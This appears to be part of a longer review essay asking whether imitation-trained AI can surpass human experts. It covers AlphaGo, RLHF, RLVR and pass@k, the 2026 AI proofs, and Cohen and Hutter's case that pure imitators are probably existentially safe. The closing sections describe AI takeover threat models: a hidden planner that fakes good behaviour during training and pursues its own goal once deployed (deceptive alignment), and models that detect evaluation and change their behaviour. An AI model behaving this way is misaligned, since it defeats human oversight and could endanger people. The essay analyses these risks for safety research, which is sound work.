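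A simpler rule is to follow whichever teacher has the highest value in the current state. It has the same guarantee, but both neighbours have a value of −30 at home, so the learner might follow the wrong one to the bridge and gain nothing. In other tasks, the simpler rule does better.

In practice the learner doesn't know the teachers' values. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, estimates them by acting for a while, handing over to a randomly chosen teacher and recording the reward that follows. The designers can make the learner rely less on these estimates and more on its own later results. This makes the algorithm more like ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs more data but can improve further on the teachers.

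On four simulated control tasks, with partly trained networks as teachers, MAMBA outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier method that learned from only the best teacher. Adding teachers weaker than the best one still helped. The benefit was smaller on the more complex simulated robots, where the learner had to use more of its practice to estimate how well each teacher performed.

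*Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) also uses the best teacher in each state as its standard, but the learner cannot look up the teachers' values. Once a learner outperforms all its teachers, it shouldn't keep following the best of them, so *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the learner's own current policy to the set of teachers. The learner can then follow its own policy wherever all the original teachers would do worse.

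### Imitation against self-play in Go

An early comparison between imitation and practice comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions, adjusting it to win more often. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, while an earlier network trained only to imitate had won 11% against Pachi.

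The full program, AlphaGo, searches through possible continuations of a game and uses a network to suggest which moves to examine. The imitator made better suggestions than the network improved through practice, even though the latter was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while practice had concentrated the stronger network on a single best move.

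Their next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Google DeepMind (2017) says it became "its own teacher", starting from random play. In each position, it ran 1,600 simulated continuations guided by its network, which usually produced a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's move and the eventual winner of the game, which made the next searches stronger. So the network was still imitating a demonstrator, which was the same network with time to look ahead.

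In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54.3% versus 49.0%), but the self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a similar program that used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0.

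AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favour previously unknown variations. The theories of transcendence do not cover this kind of discovery.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from looking ahead during play. Without search, the larger version's network had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Go was also an unusually favourable test, because the rules determine who has won and the first version could play 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Outside games, mathematics and programming, few tasks can be scored so easily and reliably.

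### People as judges

When a task has no score, engineers can train a reward model on people's judgements. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested this on nine video games. The learner first copied an expert game tester. It then played by itself, while a judge chose the better of two clips, each less than two seconds long, many times over. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with essentially the same formula as T-REX and trained the learner to score well on it. Because the clips showed the learner's own play, the judge could favour behaviour that no demonstrator had shown.

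With about 1,000 comparisons, the learner did better than imitation alone in seven of the nine games. It beat the expert in only two, Pong and Enduro, and the expert was relatively poor at Enduro. In most of the other games, feedback recovered some of the performance lost in imitation.

Most of the comparisons also came from a program that used the game's true score. When human contractors judged the clips instead, the learner did better in Beam Rider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same in most of the others. Ibarz and colleagues had told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. But the contractors tended to favour clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the learner got stuck repeating the behaviour they had approved. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalised dying, which does not lower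 the game's score, though this may be more a disagreement about the goal than a mistake.

Judges can compare only what the learner shows them. Without demonstrations, the learner made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a beginner rarely reaches anything worth approving. Demonstrations could also hold the learner back. One version automatically marked the expert's clips as better than the learner's early attempts, which hurt performance in Breakout because the expert never used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall.

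Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared imitation and feedback in language models. Their task was to summarise posts on the discussion site Reddit, where the posters had written short summaries of their own. One set of models learned only to imitate these summaries. For the others, paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, the researchers trained a reward model $r$ on the choices, and reinforcement learning then maximised

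$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{copy}}(y \mid x)}$$

for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. The second term penalises the learner for writing summaries that the copier would have been unlikely to write. It keeps the learner close to the kind of text on which the reward model had been trained, since a learner can exploit the model's errors elsewhere.

Labellers preferred the copier's summary to the poster's 43% of the time. For a feedback-trained model a tenth of the copier's size, the figure was 61%. All the models wrote at a temperature of zero, which gave the copier any advantage that comes from dropping random mistakes, but it still did worse than the people it had copied. The feedback-trained models led partly because they wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

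The posters were not professional writers, so their summaries were fairly easy to improve on. Judgements of summaries are also noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The experiment shows that feedback can help a learner outperform the writers it copied, but because different people wrote and judged the summaries, it doesn't show that the same person judges summaries better than they write them.

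### Robots that practise

Robots often learn first from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arms remotely. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence improved a robot model, also called $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, through its own attempts. The model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. After training on demonstrations, the robot attempts a task, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes steps in to correct the robot. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds, with a large penalty for failure.

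This prediction lets the system score individual actions. Suppose the network expects a driver to need another 30 minutes. The driver takes a turn, and two minutes later it expects 25 more. The turn's *advantage* is

$$-2 + (-25) - (-30) = +3$$

so it saved three minutes compared with what the network had expected. The system labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trains the robot model to predict actions from their labels. In use, the robot always runs with the label set to "positive". It is therefore still imitating, but it imitates the better part of everything that it and its operators have done. The method also labels every human correction as positive, which amounts to a simple error model in which experts always correct well.

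On folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and cut failures by about half. On folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number completed per hour by 50%. Amin and colleagues want robots to exceed the speed and reliability of human teleoperation, but they compare their robot's policy only with other robot policies, so their results don't show whether the robot outperformed its operators.

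In *RL-100* (2025), robots succeeded more often and finished sooner than human teleoperators across eight real-world tasks. In seven of the tasks, the only reward was a single point, which a supervisor gave by pressing a key when the robot succeeded. Noticing success takes much less skill than steering a robot arm. However, steering an arm remotely can be awkward, so a robot that beats a teleoperator may still be slower than a person using their own hands.

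Greater speed is also weak evidence that practice has helped. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide how fast a robot performs each part of a copied movement, and its robots work over 2.4 times as fast as the imitation-trained policies it starts from. But *FreeSpeed* (2026) speeds up copied movements with no further training. On four real-robot tasks, its average success rate across six faster and slower settings was 94.0%, compared with 93.8% at the original speed, and the robot ran up to 1.97 times as fast. A simpler method succeeded only 77.5% of the time at double speed. Some of the extra laundry that $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ folded per hour might therefore have been possible without practice. Its lower failure rate is better evidence that it learned from its own attempts.

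## How did language models trained on human text come to outdo human experts?

Practice has made some robots faster than their teleoperators, and it has taken language models much further. In the autumn of 2026, language models settled mathematical questions that experts had worked on for decades. These models first learned to predict what people write, then practised on problems whose answers a computer can check.

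### Predicting text, then practising

Developers begin by training a network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. This is behavioural cloning with the writers as demonstrators, and it produces a *base model*. Given a mathematics problem, a base model adds whatever usually follows such a problem in text, which could be a correct solution, a typical student's error or another problem.

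Developers then use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the process:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program called a verifier gives a solution 1 point if the final answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
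3. The training algorithm makes the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less probable.

If $V(x,y)$ is the verifier's score for solution $y$ to problem $x$, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[V(x,y)\big]$$

Since every score is 0 or 1, the average score is the share of attempts that succeed. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

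The reward depends only on the result, so a model earns full reward for a method that works even if no person has written it down. Text prediction does not particularly encourage such methods.

### Proofs that nobody had demonstrated

In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean can evaluate a learner's work independently, because the software checks every step of a proof and doesn't need the answer in advance.

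On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries by its models. One is a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which concerns waves that come to a focus. The Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (Zhang, 2026) explains that, under the conjecture, the most extreme focusing can only be brief, so waves are much less focused at a typical moment than in the worst case. The model proved the conjecture in every dimension using a new auxiliary equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about the size of sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction, and Stein's restriction conjecture. The model produced the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean followed the next day.

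Another of the three results is harder to explain as a copy of expert opinion. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be made true takes exponential time in the worst case. Zhang reports that researchers generally believed it and that hundreds of papers derived other results from it. OpenAI's model proved it false. A majority vote among computer scientists would have given the wrong answer, so the model can't have outdone them by averaging out their scattered mistakes.

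The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture turned out to be true, as Aaronson and Ambainis had expected. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about random data, an ordinary computer can nearly always approximate a quantum computer's answer without reading exponentially more of the data. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of a run. The Lean proof checker accepted it, and the system then improved the result twice. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that most researchers in the field had already doubted that the speedups the conjecture rules out existed, but nobody had supplied a proof for a model to copy.

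The Aaronson–Ambainis proof draws on human work. PSI credits ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and four Stanford researchers who studied the proof wrote that it "draws on and extends several lines of work". Of the three modes of transcendence, combining knowledge from several experts comes closest to this, but extending that knowledge, as the researchers say the proof does, is more than combining it.

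People also took part in some of these discoveries. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Because a mathematician and a model worked together, the result doesn't show how a model alone compares with a mathematician. The clearest case of a model working alone came in May, when a general-purpose reasoning model used by OpenAI disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at that problem in particular.

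Other results depended on a very large search. In September, OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that this took roughly 10,000 agents and "millions of dollars". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related questions with Alpöge, asked publicly whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them, which would mean that people supplied part of the idea.

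So the finished systems combine human text, practice, a great many attempts and sometimes human guidance. Researchers can't tell from the systems' successes how much each contributed. To find out, they have to compare a model before and after practice.

### What happens when the base model gets more attempts

Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025. They suspected that testing a model on one attempt per problem underestimates what it can do, so they used a measure called *pass@k*. The model makes $k$ attempts, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. If each attempt at problem $x$ succeeds with probability $p_x$, then

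$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - (1-p_x)^k\big]$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. After practice, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

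Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR directly after text prediction. The RLVR versions did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at $k = 128$. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, one RLVR version was nearly 30% ahead at $k = 1$ but fell behind as $k$ grew.

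They also followed a model through training. Its success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

The training objective helps to explain the fall. It counts only single attempts, so it includes no incentive to preserve a method that rarely works. A method that appears in one in 200 attempts has about a 4% chance of appearing among the eight attempts in a training round. It will seldom earn a reward, and it can become rarer as training makes other methods more common.

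A base model might also reach the right answer by luck if it has hundreds of chances, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school problems, the base model had answered 25 of the hardest correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The same was true of 23 out of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the base model had valid reasoning in five of six clear cases and the trained model in four of six. Luck is an even less likely explanation in programming, where a solution must pass every test.

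Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what current RLVR can achieve. In their tests, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. With each of the six training algorithms they tried, the trained model's score on a single attempt remained more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Raising the temperature to make the trained model's answers more varied only partly closed its gap with the base model when both had many attempts per problem.

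Copying, by contrast, did extend a model's range. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. This training, called distillation, raised the smaller model's pass@k above its base model's at every $k$ they tested. But DeepSeek-R1 had practised on problems with checkable answers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the abilities it passed on came from that practice or from its larger base model.

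### Is a rare ability already an ability?

Much of this dispute is about what counts as something a base model can do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This reply is fair for competition problems, where one good idea and a page of working are often enough.

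It is less convincing for long tasks. Suppose a proof requires 100 correct steps, and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If practice raises the success rate to 99% per step, more than one attempt in three will succeed. Even if the model has learned no new kind of step, it can now finish proofs that it was unlikely to finish in any ordinary number of attempts.

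The base model's extra successes are also useful only to someone who can recognise them. If 10,000 agents attempt a proof and only one succeeds, Lean can identify the correct proof. A person asking for medical advice can't read 256 answers and choose the right one, so the single-attempt score matters far more to them.

Later experiments have tried to find abilities that practice adds. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested a model at several points during RLVR, each time giving it 256 new attempts at every problem that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model came to solve some of these problems, both among mathematics problems similar to the training set and on a separate benchmark. As training went on, however, it increasingly failed other problems that it had been able to solve, so pass@256 can fall even when the model has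 learned to solve new problems.

Selection may explain some of those gains. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, without any training. A second experiment in the same paper avoids this difficulty. When training updates came only from the hardest problems, those with no success in eight attempts, the model's overall pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. That contradicts the idea of a fixed ceiling, though it doesn't show how far practice can improve a model beyond it.

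The choice of training problems seems to matter a good deal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on an ordered progression of problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Easier problems give the model successes to build on when a hard one would earn no reward.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes treating practice as three jobs: preserving rare solutions that work, making reliable solutions more frequent, and discovering new ones. Ordinary RLVR mainly does the second. The paper's method protects problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and most of its advantage came from not losing the ability to solve them, which is useful but doesn't discover new solutions. The method also has to estimate which problems need protection from a few noisy attempts, so it misses some.

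Evidence for the ceiling also comes from inside the network. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR improved behaviour by changing the final distribution of outputs, while the network's internal representations of arithmetic errors changed little. Similarly, the chess network Maia-2 represented threats even when it was predicting players who would miss them. But arithmetic errors are a narrow subject, and a model might combine unchanged representations in new ways.

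In models of the size that Yue and colleagues tested, practice mostly made existing solutions more reliable, though it also added some new ones when the training problems were well chosen. It is an open question whether this holds for the systems behind the 2026 proofs. A direct test would be to give the base model of one of those systems as many attempts as the trained system had, and check the results with Lean.

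### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the field has relied on human data for too long. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future systems would learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. Sutton repeated the argument in a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, which Jin (2026) reports in detail in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*.

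Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour. He said that language models learn to behave as people do, but have no goal and receive no reward, so they have no basis for judging whether an action was good or bad, or whether a statement is true. Developers have also used up much of the high-quality text, and a method that transfers knowledge from people to machines cannot create knowledge that people lack. An agent that learns from its own actions doesn't run out of data, because as it improves, it reaches new situations to learn from. Sutton's examples of such agents were AlphaGo and AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems.

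His description fits a base model better than the systems people now use. RLVR supplies the reward he says is missing, though only for tasks with a checkable result. The claim that systems built on human text can't discover anything was already doubtful in July, two months after the unit-distance result, and the proofs of the following autumn refute it.

Those proofs are still good evidence for another part of his argument. A system that can test its work against something other than human opinion can show that human opinion is wrong, as happened with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

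Imitation is harder to do without at the start of training. AlphaGo Zero learned Go with no human games, but every game of Go has a winner, so even two random players produce a useful result. Random text almost never contains a proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of typing a particular ten-token answer at random is one in $10^{50}$, so a learner that started there would practically never earn a reward. Text prediction raises the success rate to one in ten or one in a hundred, which practice can then improve. The learner in the earlier Atari experiments had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, making no progress in Montezuma's Revenge until it had demonstrations.

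Sutton plans to go well beyond adding rewards to language models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton founded Oak Lab in July to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Such an agent could eventually make human text unnecessary, but the 2026 proofs came from systems that were first trained on it.

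### Where nobody can check the answer

Most expert work has no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. A researcher choosing a project, for instance, has to judge whether it is worth months of effort before there are any results to test that judgment.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety experiments. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark kept only judgements they held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's choice 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

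Random guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs, a guesser would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. So the result is weak evidence that even the best model had any of the judgement the benchmark measures.

One commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers and the model were both too limited. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might change both figures.

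The scoring also means *TASTE* can show that a model falls short of experts but not that it has overtaken them. A model earns points by agreeing with experts, so it would lose a point for recognising a good proposal they had undervalued. Baig and colleagues chose the task because automating safety research will require models to do well at work that is hard to verify, and that difficulty left them with no better standard than expert opinion.

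A model could practise this kind of judgement on research with measurable results, where it can use the disappointing result of a poorly chosen experiment to choose the next one. In *TASTE*, it has to judge a proposal from the description alone. Even carrying out a safety proposal may not give a clear result, because a system that behaves well in every test could still fail in a situation nobody thought to include.

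## Is a learner that only imitates humans safe?

If people can't reliably check a machine's decisions, one option is a machine that only does what a person would do. A pure imitator is much less likely to outperform people, but it might also avoid the dangers of pursuing a goal too well. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that such a machine would probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction, which is the gravest worry about advanced AI.

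They argue that an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of anyone, because no person has ever gained total control over humanity and very few who did would accept human extinction. Training an imitator reduces the differences between its behaviour and people's, so better training should make this outcome less likely. For a learner rewarded for results, better training can make it more likely, because seizing control might be an effective way to get more reward.

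The conclusion is narrow, since an imitator of people could still lie, steal or start a war. The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Nobody has taken control of humanity, but nobody has had the means to, so history doesn't show how many people would have refused. An imitator with ordinary human abilities would also lack the means, but one with much greater abilities would have to choose whether to take control, and no recording shows a person making that choice. The premise that hardly anyone wants humanity to die out is more secure, because it doesn't depend on people lacking power.

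The argument also depends on the imitator being accurate in rare situations. Suppose one situation in a million offers a real chance to seize power. A learner that acted exactly like a person except in those situations, where it acted nothing like one, would still match people 99.9999% of the time, so ordinary test scores would not reveal the problem. But a random mistake at that moment would almost certainly be harmless, because taking over the world requires a long series of actions that all serve the same end. Most of the arguments against Cohen and Hutter are therefore about how a component with its own goal could arise inside an imitator and take over its behaviour.

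### Four arguments with short replies

Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments in all. Four of them need only a brief account:

- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that the part making these decisions might seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to believe that its choices reach any further.
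- Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might come to believe that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and would then reproduce any false data they inserted to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds, and that a direct draw from that range explains the data more simply.
- Branwen described in 2022 how a text imitator might treat its own output as a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors can't write a plan that would really work, so a faithful imitation of them won't either.
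- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human planning contains a planner, which might plan to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out which emails would achieve a goal does not send them.

If the imitator can send emails, the last reply also assumes accurate imitation, because the reply works only if the imitator emails the planner's ideas exactly when a person would have.

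### Is perfect planning simpler than human planning?

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitating people may be unsafe because people plan. A learner that predicts people well should learn something like their planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. People look only so far ahead and want only so much. A planner without these limits may be simpler to describe, so a learner that favours simple explanations might adopt it. It would then pursue ordinary human aims by extreme means, such as taking control of everything that could interfere with them. Krueger was uncertain how much this matters and noted that small errors in imitation might be harmless.

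Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule out the unlimited planner. A commuter who cared only about arriving quickly would drive through red lights, but the real commuter waits at them, and every wait is evidence against the simpler description. Suppose the simpler description is 20 bits shorter than the correct one, which makes it about a million times more probable before the learner sees any data. If it gives each recorded action half the probability that the correct description does, 20 actions cancel its advantage, and after 40 it is about a million times less probable than the correct one.

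Cohen and Hutter also consider a learner that plans like a person in most situations but perfectly in the few where the recorded actions happened to be the best possible. This model would be more complicated than one that always plans like a person, because it would have to switch between two kinds of planning. And nobody could assemble a dataset of only perfect actions, because people can't generally recognise them. Cohen and Hutter think Krueger's argument confuses the competence of careful human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, with the competence to take over the world to be certain of success, which no recording contains.

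This reply is convincing for limits that show up in everyday behaviour, but less so for limits that would matter only to someone with enormous power. Recordings show people waiting at red lights, but they don't show what would restrain a person who could take over a country with little effort. Two planners that differ only in that situation fit the recordings equally well, and the learner may choose the simpler one.

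Neural networks also don't keep a list of hypotheses and eliminate them one at a time. A network might learn that people plan, and only later learn how limited their planning is. This would be dangerous only if someone deployed the network at that stage, since a network that is still predicting recordings doesn't act on the world. But some networks never learn to imitate exactly, because they are too small or lack information that the person had. Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how the system approximates an objective it can't meet.

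### An imitator that only pretends

The most elaborate argument adapts a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Applied to an imitator, it runs as follows:

1. Training produces a network that contains a planner with its own goal, as well as a component that predicts people.
2. The planner knows that it is in training, and that training will alter it if the network predicts badly.
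3. It lets the accurate predictions through, so that training leaves it alone.
4. Once people put the network to use, the planner acts on its own goal.

This network would predict the recordings as well as an honest imitator, so training scores would not distinguish the two. Cohen and Hutter observe that Hubinger and colleagues drew their examples from reinforcement learning, and that the argument needs separate support for imitators.

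They doubt that the planner would have the beliefs in step 2. A planner that exists because it helps the network predict doesn't need to believe that the world, or the planner itself, continues after each prediction. It has also never observed its output affecting anything outside the network.

This objection looks weaker for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of how developers train and test such models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the AI safety organisation LawZero, cites research in which AI systems detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. But those systems were probably not pure imitators, and a model can know how training works without having a goal that depends on surviving it.

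Cohen and Hutter also argue that the planner couldn't protect itself from being changed by training. Its only job during training is to approve every prediction, which takes no intelligence. Training adjusts the network's parameters to improve its predictions, so the parameters that hold the planner's goal should gradually drift or be repurposed to improve predictions. The planner can't steer these changes, because if it withholds approval, the predictions get worse and training corrects it.

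Cohen and Hutter expect the same pressure to apply even if the planner and the predictor share parameters. They compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist in an audio recording. If the network then trains only on pictures, it will slowly lose the ability to name artists.

The argument's proponents accept that it is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's design. It also doesn't show how fast the planner would disappear. Training changes a parameter only to the extent that the change would improve predictions. A planner that approves everything doesn't make predictions worse, so its goal could last a long time.

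### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A learner can ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design a learner that does this and prove a limit on how much more likely any event becomes when the learner acts instead of the demonstrator. The limit holds even if the learner cannot start again after each attempt, which earlier guarantees assumed it could.

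The learner starts with a list of candidate descriptions of the demonstrator and gives each one a weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, candidates that predicted the action well gain weight. At each step the learner consults the leading candidates. A candidate counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. The learner then takes each action $a$ with the *lowest* probability that any leading candidate gives it, and uses the leftover probability $\theta$ to ask the demonstrator to choose:

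$$p(a) = \min_{k\,\in\,\text{leading}} \pi_k(a \mid h), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far. Suppose one leading candidate predicts that the commuter turns left at a junction 90% of the time and right 10%, while another predicts 70% and 30%. The learner then turns left 70% of the time, turns right 10% of the time, and asks the remaining 20% of the time. If the two candidates agreed, it would never ask.

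If the true description is among the leaders, the learner never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would, because it uses the lowest probability on offer. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses. The total probability of any action is therefore at most

$$(1+\theta)\,\pi_D(a \mid h)$$

where $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy. If the 90% candidate is the true one, the car turns right with probability $0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.12$, which is 1.2 times the commuter's own rate. These factors multiply over time. If $\theta$ is 1% at each of 100 steps, no outcome becomes more than 2.7 times as likely as it would have been with the demonstrator in charge. Anything the demonstrator would never do remains impossible.

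The result is useful only if the learner eventually stops asking so often. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^{3}\Big] \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the weight that the true description had at the start. The sum runs over all future steps and stays finite, so the questions must become rarer.

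In one test, the learner imitated a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. A client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The learner started with about half a million candidate descriptions of the agent. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The learner asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any run.

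The theorems guarantee far less than this. Take two actions, a starting weight of $w = 0.01$ for the true description, and $\alpha = 0.0001$. The true description stays among the leaders with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w = 99\%$, but the right-hand side of the inequality is about 5 quadrillion. Since no step can add more than 1 to the sum, the inequality doesn't rule out the learner asking a question at every one of the first 5 quadrillion steps. The paper's general theorem about unlikely events is just as loose. With these numbers and 1,000 steps, it gives a meaningful limit on the learner's chance of causing a disaster only if the demonstrator's own chance has some seven million zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better limit is possible.

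The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The true description of the demonstrator has to be on the list, although no program is likely to describe a person exactly. Designers have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$, which they don't know. The world must respond to an action in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it. The demonstrator has to stay available indefinitely and answer before the learner acts, which would be difficult in a moving car. The full method is also hard to compute because it considers an enormous number of programs. A reader commenting on a later paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues called it computationally intractable without approximations.

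### Would a safe imitator be powerful?

An imitator that asks for help still learns only what its demonstrator does. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation can capture what a person knows now but not the process by which they learn more. If so, a learner that is safe because it only imitates people may not be powerful.

The argument uses a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch, changing its own weights over a million rounds of practice. Suppose engineers train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this practice, then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program as it improves, the transformer would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the program achieves by changing its weights. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because its hypotheses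 would include the learning program itself. A real transformer can learn only the closest imitation that transformers are capable of. By the same reasoning, a language model could imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying new mathematics, but not someone who spends years building an entirely new field.

Commenters on the post objected that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them later. Byrnes replied by imagining that developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then give it textbooks on the subject. He argued that the model couldn't understand the books, because each sentence about eigenvectors assumes an understanding of matrices. Its own notes would be no easier to understand, because its weights would not have changed. One commenter thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit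 it better. Nobody has run the experiment, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 don't settle the question, because the systems behind them had learned through practice as well as imitation.

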